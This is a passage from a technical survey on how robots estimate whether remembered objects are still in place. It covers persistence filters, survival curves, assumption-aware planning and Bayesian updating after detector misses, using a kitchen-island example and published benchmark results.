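ObsMem's labels have a more basic weakness. A belief stays fresh until the software counts an event that may have changed it, so the software needs a report of that event. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Bob enters a room outside the robot's view, and ObsMem can then mark the laptop's location as uncertain. But the gate at the start of the process rejects any event the robot did not witness, so Bob's visit would never enter the robot's memory.

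The problem is easy to overlook in a simulation because the program that runs the simulated household has a complete list of events and observers. Nobody has such a list for a real home, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed robot's perception software would have to supply this information.

In the original kitchen example, the robot is elsewhere when the island moves. At 10:25 the software still labels the island's position "fresh" because the robot observed it directly and the software has counted no events and has no conflicting evidence. For a robot that was elsewhere, the label means only that it has received no information about a change. The label would be the same a week later, because the rules do not include elapsed time.

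One remedy is for the software to record when the island was in view and remove the fresh label from any movable object once the robot turns away. This rule requires a record of where the cameras pointed, but no information about other people. However, almost everything in a home would be stale almost all the time, and a robot that rechecked every stale belief would get little done. Motion detectors or door contacts would reduce the rechecking by indicating whether anyone had been in the kitchen. Without them, the software needs a persistence probability that falls over time at a rate suited to the object, because a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish an island nobody has watched for a minute from one nobody has watched for a week.

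### Planning with assumptions in the open

A robot in an unfamiliar building cannot wait until it knows everything before it plans. It has to assume, for example, that some corridor leads somewhere useful, or it will never set off. Hanheide and colleagues let Dora's planner make such assumptions but require it to label them. For any fact v, K(v) means that the robot knows the value of v, and A(v, x) means that the planner assumes the value is x. If a physical action requires v to equal x, the plan must contain A(v, x) and must also make K(v) true before the action starts.

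In one run, Dora started without a map and had to find a magazine. The planner assumed that an unexplored opening led to a meeting room (probability 0.30) and that the meeting room contained a magazine (probability 0.80), which gave the plan about a 24% chance of working. The robot must know which room it is in before it can search, so the plan first moved Dora through the opening, where its sensors would identify the room. If it wasn't a meeting room, the planner would make a new plan.

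To discourage far-fetched assumptions, the planner looks for the plan π with the lowest cost:

c(π) = Σ c(a) + (1 − Π ρ(a)) × R

The sum adds the cost of every action a. The product multiplies their probabilities of success ρ(a), including those of the assumptions, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. Three assumptions with a probability of 0.9 each have about a 73% chance of all being true, so the planner adds 27% of the reward to the cost of that plan's actions.

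In the glass example, such a planner could assume that the island is by the window when planning the drive, but it would have to schedule a look at the island before the robot releases the glass. This works only if the planner receives the position as an assumption. Dora's planner treats any fact with a definite value at the start of planning as known, and the stored 10:00 position is a definite value, so the planner would not schedule a look. Labels like ObsMem's could solve this problem if the software marked every belief that was not fresh as an assumption before passing it to the planner.

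### What open assumptions buy after a failure

When Dora runs out of promising plans, at least one assumption in each of them must have been wrong, which gives the robot a short list of possible errors. Its planner then searches for a new set of assumptions that, combined with the actions Dora took, would have led to what its sensors detected. The new assumptions must describe a specific state of the world, because merely withdrawing an old one ("I don't know where the magazine is") would be consistent with any failed search.

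In one test the researchers hid the magazine and confined Dora to the meeting room. The most probable explanation for not finding it was that the magazine was inside a container in the room. In two further tests, Dora looked for a person who could help check its explanation by answering questions, such as whether there was a container in the room. It asked all four questions in one test and stopped after the second in the other.

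Hanheide and colleagues carried out 46 runs in an office. They report that the system explained nine of ten failed searches, although their table of runs lists two with no explanation. In one of the two, the planner ran out of memory. In the other, Dora's vision software mistook something else for the magazine, so the robot recorded a success and did not look for an explanation. As with the household robot's "glass on counter" error, the robot starts searching for a wrong assumption only when it notices a failure.

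An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. In another run, the magazine was in an office that Dora had failed to enter because of a perception error. The system concluded that the magazine was in a container in the meeting room. That was reasonable given its stored probabilities, but anyone who acted on it would have searched the wrong room.

The method cannot explain changes outside the planner's model. If someone moves an object that the model treats as fixed, no set of assumptions can account for the move. Hanheide and colleagues write that many robot failures come from violations of tacit design assumptions, which designers do not readily write down. Any belief inventory has the same limit, because it can only help with the conditions its author thought of. An author who had only seen fixed worktops might leave out the counter's position.

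### Tracing a broken glass to a belief

If the robot saves its inventory when it opens the gripper, an investigator can see what the software believed about the island and on what evidence. Among the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, no benchmark for embodied agents scores whether an agent's records can explain a wrong physical action. The survey describes its collection as incomplete, so such a benchmark may exist elsewhere.

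Several benchmarks come close to testing whether a robot can list the beliefs an action depends on. WorldLines scores whether a memory system can retrieve the events behind an answer, which explaining an action would also require. EMEM uses experimental designs from psychology to separate false memories from faults in spatial storage, but it does not check whether the agent removes an imaginary object from plans that already depend on it. Chen and colleagues also want evaluations to test whether an agent corrects stale beliefs and resolves contradictions. For robots, the survey proposes a check on which beliefs can be used to authorise an irreversible movement, and a log complete enough to trace a physical error to the stored belief that caused it.

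The closest measurement in the survey comes from a small pilot with software agents. It tested them on fifteen duties, such as noting that a permission had lapsed, reporting a conflict between two users and logging the reversal of an action. Three systems that stored the full text of every event fulfilled seven each. Two that reduced the events to short facts fulfilled four and three. A program with a dedicated field for each kind of information fulfilled all fifteen, as expected, since it followed the test's rules directly. The survey attributes the low scores to missing fields, since a sentence such as "the island is by the window" doesn't record who saw it there, when, or what has happened since. But the pilot did not test the short-fact systems with those fields added, so it doesn't show how much the fields would improve their scores.

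## Estimating whether an object is still where it was seen

How quickly a robot should lose confidence in a stored position depends on how long the object usually stays in one place. Statisticians describe this with a survival function, S(t), the probability that the object stays in place for longer than a time t. If the robot saw the object at time zero and has learned nothing since, S(t) is the probability that the object is still there at time t, called the persistence probability.

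The simplest survival function is exponential, S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time an object stays in one place. Suppose a household cup stays in one place for 8 hours on average. Two hours after the robot saw the cup, the probability that it is still there is e^(−2/8), or 0.78. After 24 hours it is e^(−24/8), or 0.05. An error in m makes these probabilities wrong. If the cup actually stays for 2 hours on average, the probability after two hours is 0.37 rather than 0.78.

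The exponential curve also assumes that someone is equally likely to move the cup in any hour, however long it has stood there. A cup beside someone's breakfast may be gone within minutes, but if it is still there at noon, it may well stay until evening. The Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), allows the likelihood of a move to change over time. The scale λ sets how long stays typically last. With k below 1, a move becomes less likely the longer the object has stayed, and with k above 1 it becomes more likely. With k equal to 1, the curve is exponential.

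### The persistence filter

A robot can also look again, with a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. The persistence filter (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) combines elapsed time with detector readings, and a lot of later work builds on it. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) restates the filter's equations, which amount to four steps.

1. The designer chooses a survival prior, a probability distribution over T, the time at which the object leaves.
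2. The designer describes the detector with two numbers. One is its false-negative rate, and the other is its false-alarm rate, the share of looks at an empty spot in which it reports the object anyway.
3. For each possible departure time, the software calculates how probable the actual readings would be. If the cup left at noon, a sighting at 11:00 was a correct detection and a sighting at 13:00 was a false alarm.
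4. The software applies Bayes' rule:

p(still there at t | readings) = p(readings | T ≥ t) × S(t) / p(readings)

The denominator adds up a term for each possible history: the object left before the first look, left between two looks, or has not left yet. The software keeps a running total of these terms, so each new reading takes the same small amount of computation however long the record is.

Suppose the detector reports a visible cup 90% of the time and reports a cup at an empty spot 1% of the time. For the cup with a mean stay of 8 hours, the table shows how a single new sighting changes the probability that it is still there.

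| Time since the last sighting | Before the new look | After the detector reports the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.78 | 0.997 |
| 24 hours | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 1 week | 0.0000000008 | 0.00000007 |

In the first row, the sighting has almost the same effect as starting the estimate over, and two hours later the probability is back to 0.78. When the detector doesn't find the cup, the same formula lowers the probability by an amount that depends on how often the detector overlooks a cup that is there.

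In the last row, someone has put the cup back after a week and the robot's camera is pointing at it, but the filter still treats the sighting as a false alarm. It would take five sightings in a row to bring the probability that the cup is there above one half, because the filter allows an object to leave but never to return.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues list this as one of three limits. The other two are that the filter has only one hypothesis about how long an object stays and that someone must set the survival prior's parameters in advance. The last criticism is a little harsh because, according to Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026) in *Which Objects Stay?*, Rosen and his co-authors also suggested spreading the prior over many possible rates, so that confidence in an object grows the longer it stays. But every object shares that prior, so a mug and a refrigerator start with the same forecast.

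### Objects that come back

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues built Perpetua, a system that alternates between two sets of filters. Persistence filters estimate the probability that an object is still present. When that probability falls below 0.05, Perpetua switches to emergence filters, which use the same mathematics with presence and absence swapped. It switches back when they estimate the probability of presence to be above 0.95.

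Each set can hold several filters with different typical durations, and the software uses the one that best fits recent readings. An office door, for example, might need one duration for working days and another for weekends. Perpetua learns the durations from past readings by repeatedly estimating when each change probably happened, then re-estimating the durations from those times.

In the first experiment, a robot circled a simulated room with eight landmarks, four of which appeared and disappeared at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes. Perpetua learned from 12 hours of readings and was tested for 3 hours. The detector's false positive and false negative rates were both 10%. The main score was the average gap between the predicted probability that a landmark was present and the true value, which was 1 if it was there and 0 if it wasn't. Perpetua's error was 0.010, compared with 0.110 for the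 best of four other methods and 0.125 for the persistence filter.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave that persistence filter several learned durations too, so its larger error is probably mostly because it can't handle objects that return. The simulator drew its intervals from the same family of curves that Perpetua's best version assumes. This might have made the task easier, but a version with exponential curves did nearly as well (0.015).

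The second experiment used photographs of a car park, taken every five minutes for more than 30 days from two floors of a building. The margins were much smaller than in the first experiment. On the view with 28 spaces, Perpetua's balanced accuracy, which counts occupied and empty spaces equally, was 0.823, against 0.813 for the best rival. On the view with 45 spaces, the figures were 0.798 and 0.792, but the rival had the smaller average error. The persistence filter scored 0.512 on the first view, barely better than guessing. For predictions more than ten hours ahead on the second view, two methods that only extrapolate from past patterns did better than any filter.

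A parking space counts as occupied no matter which car is in it. Knowing only that a spot is occupied is enough for a robot that needs some surface to set a glass on, but it would not help one that has to fetch a particular person's cup.

### Estimating a lifetime from one picture

Perpetua needs a record of an object coming and going, which a robot does not have for something it has just seen for the first time. A robot can instead use the kind of object to set how quickly its confidence decays. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every class of object as static or dynamic, and the robot's confidence in a chair's position then decays faster than its confidence in a coffee table's. In an area with several offices and a hallway, the robot used these confidence scores to choose where to go and detected 87.5% of added objects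 and all removed ones within ten minutes. A robot patrolling on a grid detected 25% of the added objects and none of the removed ones.

A class label cannot distinguish between objects of the same kind in different situations. *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a car at a traffic light and a car in a parking space. In its system, a vision-language model (VLM) describes the whole scene and then the object. A second step uses only these descriptions to estimate when a quarter of comparable objects would have left and when three quarters would have. These two times determine a Weibull curve, which serves as the survival prior of an ordinary persistence filter.

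For a cutting board that someone is washing at a sink, the two times were less than 0.1 seconds and 0.4 seconds. For a board lying on a counter, they were 10 minutes and 2 hours. The counter times give a k of about 0.63 and a 41% chance that the board is still there after an hour. A simpler method that looked up lifetimes by object class gave both boards 15 minutes to 2 days.

Adkins and colleagues tested such first guesses on more than 250 objects that they labelled in videos of a university campus, home kitchens and city streets. They gave each method one image of an object and used it to predict whether the object would still be there at 20 later times.

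| Average error | Campus, several days | Campus, one day | Kitchens | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by class | 0.418 | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.359 |
| One direct question to the VLM | 0.207 | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.175 |
| PreSIST with the VLM | 0.175 | 0.258 | 0.139 | 0.118 |
| PreSIST, small vision model | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.165 | 0.181 |

Looking at the scene helped far more than knowing the object's class. PreSIST's extra steps made less difference. They were no better than asking the VLM directly in the kitchens, the setting closest to a household robot's work, and they were worse on the single-day campus videos. The small vision model in the last row, trained to imitate PreSIST's answers, takes about 0.04 seconds per object. The full version takes about 8 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that must act on what it has just seen.

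Adkins and colleagues also compared PreSIST with versions of Perpetua on another car park. Perpetua learned from half a day to 35 days of local records, while PreSIST used none. With little local data, both versions of PreSIST had smaller errors than Perpetua. As the records grew, Perpetua's best version became more accurate than PreSIST with the small vision model, but not than PreSIST with the full one. A vision model trained on the same local records did best. A designer could therefore start with a VLM's guess and replace it once the robot has observed a place for some weeks.

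Outdated object locations can also mislead a robot about its own position, since many robots locate themselves by comparing what they see with a stored map. A robot that is wrong about its position will put a glass down in the wrong place even if nobody has touched the counter. In a grocery store where products changed daily, Adkins and colleagues discarded every map point with a survival probability below 0.25. The average error in the camera's estimated position fell from 13.1 to 11.5 cm, and the error in its estimated direction fell from 6.7 to 4.9 degrees.

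### Learning one object's habits

A model with a fixed exponential rate gives the same forecast for a mug that has stood on a shelf for months as for one that arrived yesterday. HiPer, the system in *Which Objects Stay?*, learns a separate rate for each object. For a new object, it finds the 30 objects in its training data that are most similar in appearance and size, and estimates a rate from how long those stayed in place.

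HiPer then tracks p, the probability that the object stays put for one more day. It represents uncertainty about p with a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Each day the object stays adds one to a, each move adds one to b, and the estimate of p is a/(a + b). When the robot recognises the object in a new place, HiPer keeps the object's values of a and b.

Canh and colleagues start with values of a and b that add up to 32. If a mug stays in one place for two days on average, the probability p that it is still there a day later is e^(−1/2), or 0.61, which makes a 19.4 and b 12.6. If the robot checks daily and the mug stays put for ten days, a grows by 10 and p rises to 29.4/42, or 0.70. If someone moves the mug every second day over those ten days instead, a and b each grow by 5 and p falls to 24.4/42, or 0.58.

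The researchers tested HiPer on 120 simulated sequences, each consisting of eight visits to a home, half a day to seven days apart. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. HiPer scored 0.265, where lower is better, and a persistence filter with one tuned rate for everything scored 0.341. HiPer did better in 116 of the 120 sequences.

Most of the improvement came from basing the first guess on similar objects. The score worsened only to 0.274 when Canh and colleagues switched off the learning of individual habits, but to 0.326 when they replaced the rates of similar objects with one pooled rate. On scans of 47 real indoor environments, HiPer again beat the single-rate filter, scoring 0.310 against 0.377, but learning individual habits made no measurable difference. This was a weak test of that learning, because 44% of the predictions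 concerned objects with no history yet.

The single-rate filter beat HiPer by 0.498 to 0.427 on data from five real rooms where people rearranged objects between almost every pair of visits. If the moves are random, an object's past is little help in predicting its future. In all these tests, the researchers supplied correct outlines and tracks of the objects within each visit, which a working robot would have to produce from its own cameras.

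Canh and colleagues also tried a table of lifetimes set by hand, from one day for bread to ten years for a refrigerator. It scored 0.545 in simulation, much worse than a single pooled rate, partly because the recognition software often misclassified objects. Even with correct classes, the score improved only to 0.390. The table ranked objects well by how likely they were to stay, but its probabilities were wrong.

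### Where a moved object has gone

If the persistence probability is low, a robot shouldn't rely on the old location, but it also needs an estimate of where to look instead. *Beyond the Remembered World* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvolvingNav, which first calculates the probability ρ that an object is where the robot last saw it, then divides the remaining 1 − ρ among the other known locations and an "unknown" option for anywhere else. It uses the object's past sightings, the time of day and the day of the week to make these estimates. If the object might move again during the drive, the software calculates each probability for the time the robot would arrive.

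Gao and colleagues tested when such predictions help by running the same searches in three versions of a simulated home. They compared EvolvingNav with a "Last Seen" method, which uses the most recent sighting as the object's current location.

| Searches that found the object | Last Seen | EvolvingNav |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Objects move according to a household routine | 38.5% | 60.9% |
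| Objects move at random | 23.2% | 30.1% |

The advantage depends on objects moving in a pattern that can be learned. In the random home, a simpler neural network that did not treat staying and moving separately found slightly more objects (31.4%). If nothing moves, the old sighting is the best guide.

Trials with a wheeled-legged robot gave similar results, with 16 searches per method in each condition. When objects hadn't moved, Last Seen found the object in 11 searches and EvolvingNav in 10. When objects had moved according to routine, Last Seen succeeded in 3 and EvolvingNav in 11. When people had broken the routine, which made EvolvingNav's predictions most misleading, Last Seen succeeded in 1 and EvolvingNav in 4.

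Those failures used up time and battery charge. In these trials, a search counted as successful only if the robot had visually confirmed the object. A prediction, like the old photograph of the kitchen, can justify driving to a location but not how the robot moves its gripper once it gets there.

### When the household's routine changes

A routine can also change for a while and then return. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which one resident falls ill, stays home for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that is normally in the kitchen tends to be on a bedroom nightstand. The robot looks for objects by checking up to three rooms. Nobody tells it about the illness, so it learns only from what it sees in those rooms.

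In the simplest method, the robot lists every room where it has seen an object and checks the most recent one first. Across ten households, this method chose the right room first for 82.1% of questions. Two methods in which a language model rewrote its notes about the home every night scored 77.0% and 76.0%. When the language model could read the full list of past sightings, it scored 85.2%. Adding notes to the sightings raised this to 85.6%, a difference within the noise. Part of the simplest method's lead over the notes came from updating after every room. When it could update only at night, it did no better than the notes.

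In a longer run with three households, only the simple rule did much better in the second illness than in the first. Its accuracy on objects that change rooms fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. The drops were 51 and then 48 points for one note-writing method, and 66 and then 63 for the other. Wang and Srivastava then deleted all sightings from the first illness and ran the simple rule again. This time its accuracy fell by 61 points in the second illness, so the improvement had come from those sightings.

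The notes did record where objects went during the illness. A week after the resident recovered, 426 notes from the ten-household run still placed an object in a room where it had been during the illness. None mentioned that anyone was ill, and most gave the location with a time of day or the word "always". In a separate test, the researchers told the model beforehand that a resident was sick. It correctly predicted the rooms for 47 of 59 questions the next day, but in seven of eight runs it later dropped the illness from its notes.

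The size of the effect is uncertain because there were three households, with between 4 and 11 relevant questions in each on the first day of the second illness. The simulated robot also had perfect vision. Still, storing the sightings takes less than 75 kilobytes a day, and a summary can discard a detail that only becomes important months later.

### The moved counter

The methods above work best on objects that move often enough to leave a record, but the wheeled kitchen island seldom moves. The table of hand-set values that Canh and colleagues tested gives counters a mean stay of ten years. If the island moves at that rate, the chance that someone moves it between 10:00 and 10:25 is about 1 in 210,000. A robot that sets down twenty glasses a day, each 25 minutes after its last look, would then break one every 29 years on average.

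The first calculation about this kitchen assumed a 1 in 200 chance that the counter had moved, which meant a broken glass roughly every ten days. A 1 in 200 chance over a 25-minute gap is right for an island that someone moves every three and a half days, perhaps to mop under it. Assuming that such an island moves only once every ten years would understate the risk about a thousandfold.

The robot is therefore most confident about the object whose absence would be most surprising. Negative log-likelihood measures this surprise as a penalty, which is 1.5 if the cup is gone after two hours and 12.3 if the island is gone after 25 minutes. But an average over many objects hides such errors when they are rare. In the simulated homes, HiPer scored 0.026 on fixed objects and 0.481 on objects that people pick up, so near-certainty about furniture kept its average penalty low.

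Even a long record of observation gives the robot limited confidence that an object will stay put. Suppose the robot has seen the island in the same place for 100 days. An island with a mean stay of only 33 days would still go 100 days without moving about one time in twenty, so the robot cannot rule out a mean that short. With a 33-day mean, the risk over 25 minutes is about 1 in 1,900, a hundred times higher than under the ten-year figure. Greater confidence has to come from outside the robot's own record, such as from knowledge that a counter is bolted to the wall or experience with similar counters.

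HiPer can learn quickly that an object moves, but only after it has moved once. If HiPer started with the ten-year figure and then recognised the island in a new place, its estimate of the risk would jump from 1 in 210,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The robot would have to discover that first move with its camera rather than by dropping a glass. A VLM might shorten the ten-year estimate before the first move if it had an image showing the island's wheels. Adkins and colleagues report different estimates for the same kind of object in different situations, although their examples are cutting boards and cars.

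A single average rate can also understate the risk on days when an object moves often. Suppose the island never moves on ordinary days, but on one day in twenty the household has guests and someone moves it every three hours or so. The risk that it moves during a 25-minute gap is about 1 in 150 averaged over all days, but about 1 in 8 on a day with guests. Perpetua's several durations could represent this pattern, but only after the robot had observed a few days with guests.

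A designer can guard against overconfidence by capping the robot's estimate of how long, on average, anything not fixed to the building stays in place. The cap might be 33 days until the robot has a much longer record. For a robot handling twenty glasses a day, that cap still implies about one broken glass every three months, so the robot should look again before letting go only if preventing that breakage is worth the extra time.

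## What a failure to see an object shows

Suppose the household robot looks for the counter again before letting go of the glass, and doesn't find it. Someone may have moved the counter, or the robot may have overlooked it. The more often the robot misses a counter that is there, the less this failed search should lower its confidence that the counter is still in place.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the robot looked for the object. A depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, may show empty air where the countertop should be, or a recognition model may fail to detect the countertop in an ordinary picture. The depth camera's reading is usually stronger evidence that the countertop isn't there, because the camera normally can't see through a countertop, whereas a recognition model can miss one in plain view.

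### Empty space where the object should be

*Not Seeing is Also Believing* (Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2014) describes how a robot can use empty space to locate objects. The robot keeps two records. One gives a probability for each position an object might have, based on detections of that object. The other is an occupancy grid, which divides space into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. When the robot's camera measures the distance to a surface, the cell at the surface is probably occupied and the cells between it and the camera are probably free.

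The robot updates the two records separately and combines them only when it needs an answer about a particular object or place. Combining them at every step would waste computation because the software would have to check each newly observed free cell against every known object, even though a free cell affects only the position estimates of nearby objects.

An object at position x fills a known set of cells, so the object can be there only if all of those cells are occupied. For a single object, this gives

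P(x | all readings) ∝ P(x | detections) × Πⱼ [ P(cell j occupied | depth readings) / ψ ]

The product runs over the cells the object would fill at x, and ψ is the prior probability that a cell is occupied, before any sensor has observed it. An unobserved cell contributes ψ/ψ, or 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged. With ψ at 0.3, the value in one of their examples, a cell that is 99% certain to be free multiplies the probability by about 1/30, while one that is 99% certain to be occupied multiplies it by only 3.3.

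A free cell is stronger evidence than an occupied one because it rules out every object that would overlap it, while an occupied cell might contain something else. In one example, an object is at first equally likely to be three or five cells long. Anywhere the five-cell object could be, it would cover a cell that is almost certainly free, so the probability that the object is five cells long drops from 0.50 to 0.10.

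In the kitchen, suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.90 that the island is by the window and 0.10 that it is somewhere out of view. One free cell inside the island's expected outline reduces the first probability to 0.23, and three reduce it to 0.0003. But the formula treats the cells as independent evidence, so a single error that shifts the whole depth image could make the robot far too certain.

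Wong and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to determine whether a toy train mostly hidden behind a board had one car or two. As the researchers moved the board aside, the probability of one car rose from 0.43 to 0.73, and then the camera detected empty space where a second car would have been. In another run, the robot swept its arm through the space behind the board and hit nothing, which also ruled out a second car. The household robot could similarly lower the glass slowly and check for contact at the height where the counter should be.

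The method assumes that objects stay still and that the robot knows its own position. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of objects considered together, so Wong and colleagues suggest using the method for small areas that matter to the task, and the space under a glass is one such area.

### Bayes' rule for a miss

Many robots rely on a recognition model instead, and its misses are harder to interpret. Let p be the probability that the object is there before the look, and m the detector's false-negative rate. If the detector never gives false alarms, the probability after one miss is

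p′ = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p))

Suppose a robot starts with a 0.90 probability that an object is present, and its detector then fails to see the object. If the detector misses a present object 1 time in 16, the probability falls to 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.10), or 0.36. If it misses a present object two times in three, the probability falls only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 0.86. The table extends the calculation to repeated misses, assuming that they are independent.

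| Misses in a row | False-negative rate 1 in 16 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The starting probability matters just as much. If counters move once every ten years, the odds that the island has not moved in the last 25 minutes are about 210,000 to 1. If the robot misses an island that is there 1 time in 16, one failure to see it cuts these odds to about 13,000 to 1, and it takes five in a row to bring the probability below one half. A robot that is overconfident about the counter's position will therefore also dismiss the observation that should have corrected it.

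A false-alarm rate f changes the term (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − f), so these results barely change if the rate is as low as 1%. But some systems almost always report that they have found the object. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested methods for finding a named object in stored images of eight apartments. About 30% of the queries were for objects not in the apartment.

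In one method, a language model read captions of the most promising images and either chose one or answered "not found". It answered "not found" for only 8.5% of the absent objects. For 23.2% of the objects that were present, it either answered "not found" or chose the wrong image. If it answered "not found" more often for present objects than for absent ones, that answer would be evidence that the object was there.

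When a detector, rather than the language model, checked the images, the system correctly rejected 92.5% of absent objects but failed on 36.2% of those present. Even if all of those failures were rejections, a "not found" result would still lower the probability that an object is present from 0.90 to 0.78.

### Whether the robot could have seen the object

The formula applies only if the object would have been visible if it were still there. If someone is standing in front of the counter, the detector will miss the object whether or not it has moved. *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot memory that checks whether the object would have been visible before counting a miss.

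PBD-AG stores a three-dimensional box around each object. When the detector doesn't report an object, the software projects sample points from the object's box into the current camera image. A point passes if it is within the camera's range and inside the image, has a valid depth reading nearby, and isn't hidden by something more than 15 cm in front of it. If fewer than two points pass, the miss leaves the object's probability unchanged.

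A miss that counts halves the odds that the object exists, lowering their natural logarithm (the log-odds) by 0.70. A detector that missed half of the objects present would justify the same reduction. PBD-AG removes an object from its current map when the probability that the object exists is 0.12 or less and at least three misses have counted. It keeps the object's record and can restore the object's identity if the robot finds it again.

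Bao and colleagues tested the memory on three simulated sequences in a hotel suite, in which objects appeared, moved and disappeared. With the visibility test, PBD-AG listed a present object as absent in 1.4% of the checks. Without the test, the figure rose to 26.2%, and the system recognised 6 of the 12 changes instead of 11. The team also demonstrated PBD-AG on physical robots, but without measurements.

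As an exception to this rule, PBD-AG never removes furniture that it has pinned as fixed. If it pinned a wheeled kitchen island, the island would stay on the map no matter how often the robot failed to see it.

A yes-or-no visibility test also treats a glimpse of one corner like a full view. ECROM, the system in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), instead calculates the fraction c of a surface that the camera observed. After a failed look, it multiplies the surface's search weight by 1 − d × c, where d is the chance of detecting a visible target. If d is 0.5 and the remaining possibilities are out of view, a failed look at the whole surface lowers a weight of 0.90 to 0.82 once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A failed look at half the surface lowers it to 0.87, and an unobserved surface stays at 0.90.

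In 150 simulated searches, ECROM found the object 58.7% of the time. The rate was 54.0% when any partial view counted as a full one, and 52.0% when the software assumed the robot had fully observed every surface on every earlier tour. The difference between 58.7% and 52.0% could be due to chance. The graded measure improved the ranking of likely locations most when the robot had seen those locations least.

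On a real office floor, a robot using the ECROM memory found the object in 14 of 15 searches, compared with 10 and 11 using two other memories. In the one failure, the robot reached the right surface but the detector didn't recognise the object. A more accurate record of what the camera could see does not fix that kind of miss.

### Misses that repeat

*Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, a study from the University of Pennsylvania, measured how often recognition fails when the object is in plain view. The study used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, with four fixed cameras. A vision-language model examined each image, and a detection counted only if the model reported the target with high confidence, low ambiguity and a matching identity.

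The researchers photographed four targets from 16 positions each, which gave 256 images. By human judgement, a target was visible in 63 of them.

| Target | Views with the target visible | Missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue office chair | 15 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Red stool | 16 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Orange traffic cone | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Person | 16 | 1 | 6.2% |
| All | 63 | 21 | 33.3% |

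The VLM gave no false alarms in the other 193 images. The calculations above use its miss rates for the person (1 in 16) and the blue chair (2 in 3). The overall miss rate of 1 in 3 would be misleading for either. After six independent misses, it would put the probability that the chair is still there at 0.01, while the chair's own rate puts it at 0.44.

The cone's perfect score also calls for caution, because 16 views are too few to establish a false-negative rate of zero. A detector that misses one cone in six would still have about a 5% chance of finding it in all 16. A single miss would prove that the cone had gone if the rate were exactly zero, but at one in six it would lower the probability that the cone is still there only from 0.90 to 0.60.

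Simply paraphrasing the request did not change the miss rate, but broader descriptions such as "find the chair" recovered 11 of the 21 misses. With the broader wording, the VLM also accepted a different chair in one image.

To test whether looking again helps, the researchers chose eight viewpoints from which the chair, stool or cone was visible. Spot left each viewpoint and returned six times. In 36 of the 40 pairs of consecutive visits (90%), the VLM gave the same result both times. If the results had been independent, about 50% of the pairs would have matched. The chance of a miss was 87% after a previous miss and 6% after a detection.

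These figures come from viewpoints the researchers picked, so they don't give a general rate. They also don't show whether each result depends on the previous visit or whether the robot has a fixed blind spot for a certain object or angle. Either way, treating each miss as new evidence overstates what the robot has learned.

Suppose the VLM either always or never recognises the chair from a given viewpoint, and never recognises it from two viewpoints in three. The first miss lowers the probability that the chair is still there from 0.90 to 0.86. Five more misses from the same place add no information, because they would occur whether the chair had gone or the robot was in a blind spot, so the probability should stay at 0.86 rather than fall to 0.44. With the measured 87% chance that each miss is followed by another, six misses would lower it to about 0.75.

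Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, proposed a correction for robots that look for doors and signs. In its simplest version, the software calculates the ordinary Bayesian result and then moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = α × (result of Bayes' rule) + (1 − α) × (old belief)

The weight α is the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint divided by 3 metres, capped at 1. The researchers chose 3 metres by trial. After one miss of the blue chair, a second miss from the same place leaves the probability at 0.86. A second miss from half a metre away lowers it to 0.85, and one from 3 metres away lowers it to 0.80. A second version learns from data how closely detections from nearby viewpoints agree.

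### The same misses with the chair present and removed

The Pennsylvania team then removed the objects and sent Spot back to the same eight viewpoints, again six times each. The VLM correctly reported no target in all 48 images. But when the blue chair was present, the VLM had missed it on all six visits to each of its three viewpoints. A rule that uses only the results from these viewpoints cannot determine whether the chair is present, because the VLM reports no target on every visit in both cases.

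One of the three chair viewpoints differed between the two experiments by more than the planned angle. Before seeing the results, the researchers decided to keep it, and leaving it out does not change the conclusion.

*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* compares several rules for discarding a memory on this data. One is adapted from PBD-AG and another from LCOM, a method from *Language-Conditioned Observation Models for Visual Object Search* (Nguyen, Hrosinkov and colleagues, 2023). LCOM adjusts the assumed accuracy of the detector according to the confidence the detector reports. In earlier simulated searches, this raised the success rate from 0.46, with a fixed assumed accuracy, to 0.66.

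| Rule | Memories kept when the object was present | Memories discarded when the object was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forget misses after each search | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Discard after 1 to 3 misses | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Discard after 4 or 5 misses | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Discard after 6 misses | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| LCOM | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PBD-AG, starting probability 0.90 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PBD-AG, starting probability 0.95 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

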